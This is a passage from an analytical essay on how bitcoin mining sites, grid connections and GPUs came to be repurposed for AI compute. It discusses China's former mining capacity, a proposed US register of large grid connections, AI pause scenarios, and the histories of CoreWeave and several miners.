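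A site's power connection therefore limits how much AI compute it could host, but chip sales are needed to tell how much it does host. China shows why neither measure is enough alone. Pilz and Heim estimate that China used about 5 gigawatts for mining before its 2021 ban. At the same ratios, connections of that size could support 2.5 million H100s. But many of the mines followed cheap seasonal hydropower, and US export controls have left China's AI companies short of advanced chips, so access to old mining connections was probably never their main obstacle.

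In the United States, a register of large grid connections would be fairly cheap to keep, because utilities already have the information. It would need to include mines and factories as well as data centers, and record when a site's use changes. The 75-megawatt threshold in Texas's Senate Bill 6 is about right, since 100,000 H100s require more than that. An operator could still spread a cluster across several smaller sites, though this would make it somewhat slower.

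A register of this kind would matter more if governments ever paused AI. If they stopped companies from building AI data centers but left bitcoin mining alone, mining firms could keep collecting grid connections, then convert them to AI use within a year or two of the pause ending. AI Impacts doubts that pauses lead to sudden catch-up growth, partly because a ban on a technology also reduces demand for its inputs. Mining is a partial exception because bitcoin revenue can pay for a substation even without demand from AI, although at the hashprice of December 2026 it can barely cover the electricity.

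### Did anyone see it coming?

The miners' story may look like a case of what biologists call exaptation, in which a feature that evolved for one purpose takes on another. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew. In the miners' case, the comparison would be that machines built to make coins were later used to make AI.

Exaptation doesn't describe the GPUs well, because they were already general-purpose chips with a known use in AI when miners bought them. Researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the modern boom in deep learning, on two gaming cards in 2012, three years before Ethereum launched. Mining was itself a second use for a product designed for games. The unlocked CMP 170HX is closer to the reverse of exaptation, since its chip was originally designed for AI.

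Goldman reports that CoreWeave's founders understood early on that GPUs could do work other than mining, given software that was "endlessly scalable", and that they saw Ethereum as one of several "silos" such a cloud could serve. They did not expect AI to become so much larger than the other silos. "I would argue that no one understood it", said the chief executive, Michael Intrator, adding that everybody had been caught "on their back foot".

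CoreWeave bought a rendering service and A100s before the boom, which supports Intrator's account of having had a plan. He gave that account in 2024, on the day CoreWeave announced a valuation of $19 billion, and successful founders tend to remember having had a plan. Hut 8 had also planned to reuse some of its equipment. These companies expected to switch some hardware to other work, but they were wrong about how much work there would be and which hardware it would need.

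The case for a surprise is stronger with Bitcoin miners, who looked for cheap power where nobody else wanted it and ended up with grid connections before many others were waiting for them. None of them built a mine for that purpose. But a substation can serve a new customer without being changed, and several of these sites had already changed hands once. Riot's mine at Rockdale is on the site of a former Alcoa aluminum smelter, and TeraWulf's Lake Mariner is at a retired coal plant. AI companies are at least the third kind of user to seek the same grid connections. This looks like ordinary redeployment of a general-purpose asset whose price rose because AI developers suddenly needed so much of it.
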